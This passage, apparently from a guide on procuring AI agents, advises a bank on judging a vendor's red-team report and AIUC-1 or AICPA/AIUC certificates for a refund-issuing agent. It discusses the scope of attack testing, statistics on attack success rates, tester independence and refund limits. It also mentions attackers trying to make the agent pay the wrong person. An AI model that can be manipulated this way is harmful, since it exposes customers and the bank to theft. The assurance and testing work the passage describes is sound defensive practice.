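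AIUC's certificate involves more testing than ISO/IEC 42001 certification but has weaker separation. Zeltser suggests that buyers check for both, because AIUC's covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. Schellman says leading AI companies are adopting both standards, though it sells audits against both. Holding both certificates doesn't solve AIUC's independence problem, because repeating AIUC's attacks isn't part of an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor's job.

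### The AICPA and AIUC offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retests. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. A bank buying software in December 2026 is therefore unlikely to receive one of these reports.

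The combination could fix a weakness in SOC 2 reports, because AIUC's results would give the customer evidence of how well the agent resists attack, as well as whether the vendor runs its tests.

An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report must be independent of the vendor, but that requirement doesn't make AIUC independent of the fixes it advised on. A customer who sees the AICPA's name on the certificate could easily assume that the accountants' independence rules also cover the adversarial testing.

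The AICPA also has a conflict of interest. It sets the SOC 2 criteria and organises the peer reviews that are supposed to catch careless SOC 2 work, and it is now promoting a product based partly on SOC 2 reports. It can use the pilot to decide who may advise on fixes, who may test them and what the report must disclose about both.

### What the bank can conclude from the vendor's report

The vendor's clean report covered 2,000 conversations with version 4.0 of the refund agent, and the bank's auditor was able to check it against the server's records. Many customers will never get that access and will have only the report and the vendor's answers to their questions. Suppose the bank were in that position.

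The bank can conclude from the report alone that the vendor probably has people who know how to attack an agent, and that any flaws the vendor admits to are real. It can't conclude that the agent is safe, that version 4.1 behaves like 4.0, or that the agent is secure once the bank connects it to its own payment system.

Before deciding whether it needs another test, the bank should ask for the following:

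- Scope: which functions did the team attack, did these include payments, and did anyone remove something from the plan?
- Attack counts and success rates: how many times did the team try each kind of attack, and how often did it work? The total alone can be misleading.
- Unfixed findings: what is still open on the engineers' own list, including anything the team rated as minor?
- Version: which agent, model, instructions and tools did the team test, and what has changed since?
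- Reporting lines: who manages the testers and decides their pay, who could edit the report, and did any of the testers design the safeguards?

The second request matters because the bank's confidence depends on how the 2,000 conversations were divided among kinds of attack. If all 2,000 used the same kind and none succeeded, the bank could be 95% confident that its success rate was below about 0.15%. If the team tried 40 kinds 50 times each, again without success, the limit for any one kind would be about 6%. A criminal whose attack works 6% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

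The vendor may have good reasons to withhold the wording of an attack that still works. It could instead show the records to the bank's specialist on a screen, under a confidentiality agreement. If it won't disclose even the number of attempts or the version tested, the bank should give the clean report very little weight.

### If the vendor also has an AIUC-1 certificate

The certificate adds to the vendor's report if AIUC's tests would catch flaws that the vendor's team missed or hid. In the earlier invented example, an insider's clean report left an 18% chance of a serious flaw. If AIUC would catch and report 60% of the remaining flaws, its certificate would reduce that chance to about 8%. If AIUC mostly repeated the vendor's attacks and would catch only 10%, the chance would still be about 17%.

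The bank needs more than the certificate to tell these cases apart. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, mentions a 100-page report that comes with the certificate, and the bank should ask for the full report. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A vendor can meet some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone, so buyers should also ask which of those controls AIUC tested. The bank could also ask what AIUC advised the vendor to change.

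### When the bank should test the agent itself

The bank should run its own tests whenever the risk depends on something the vendor didn't have. For the refund agent, this includes the payment connection and the bank's refund limits and complaints procedure. The bank can build a copy of the system with fake customers and money, repeat some of the vendor's attacks, and try to make the agent pay the wrong person.

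Buyers can be biased too. If the manager who promised the board a new refund service also supervises the bank's testers, the testers have a reason to find nothing serious. They should report to someone else, such as the head of risk, who can delay the launch.

The bank also needs to decide how much damage a successful attack could do. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to cheat the agent, each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and the bank blocks anyone after five failures or one success. About 27% of these people would succeed. If the agent can refund up to €100, the bank could lose about €27,000 a year. If it can refund up to €5,000, the loss could reach €1.3 million. Lowering the limit may therefore protect the bank more cheaply than another test, and it also limits losses from attacks that no tester has thought of.

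### When to require an external tester

The bank should require an external tester if a failure would be expensive and it can't settle its doubts by checking the vendor's records or running its own tests on the agent. The case for an external tester is stronger if the vendor's red team reports to the head of the product, if the bank has nobody who knows how to attack AI agents, or if supervisors and customers will also rely on the result.

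The bank should choose the tester, even if the vendor pays. The contract should give the tester access to the payment connection and the current version, and the report should go straight to the bank. The vendor can correct factual errors and protect its secrets, but it shouldn't be able to remove a finding.

How much of this is worth doing depends on what the agent is allowed to do. One version might only answer general questions about fees and opening hours, with no access to customers' accounts, while another might issue refunds.

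| | Answers general questions | Issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm from a successful attack | A wrong or embarrassing answer | Stolen money, perhaps many times over |
| Vendor's own report | Enough, if the answers about scope and version are satisfactory | A starting point for the bank's tests |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Helpful, but the bank can do without it | Useful extra evidence if it covers payments and the current version |
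| Bank's own tests | A short trial with the bank's instructions | A full test of the payment connection before launch |
| External tester | No | Yes, unless refunds are very small or the bank's auditor and testers have resolved the doubts |
| After a change of model | Repeat the short trial | Repeat the important attacks before customers use the new version |

A small bank may not be able to persuade a large vendor to accept an external test. It can still start with the question-answering version, let only its staff issue refunds, or set a very low limit.

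An agent can also move from the left-hand column to the right without anyone buying a new product. The bank might start with the version that answers questions and switch on refunds six months later, long after the purchasing department filed the vendor's report. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes to the model and tools in advance, and the bank's own rules should require new tests before anyone gives the agent permission to move money.
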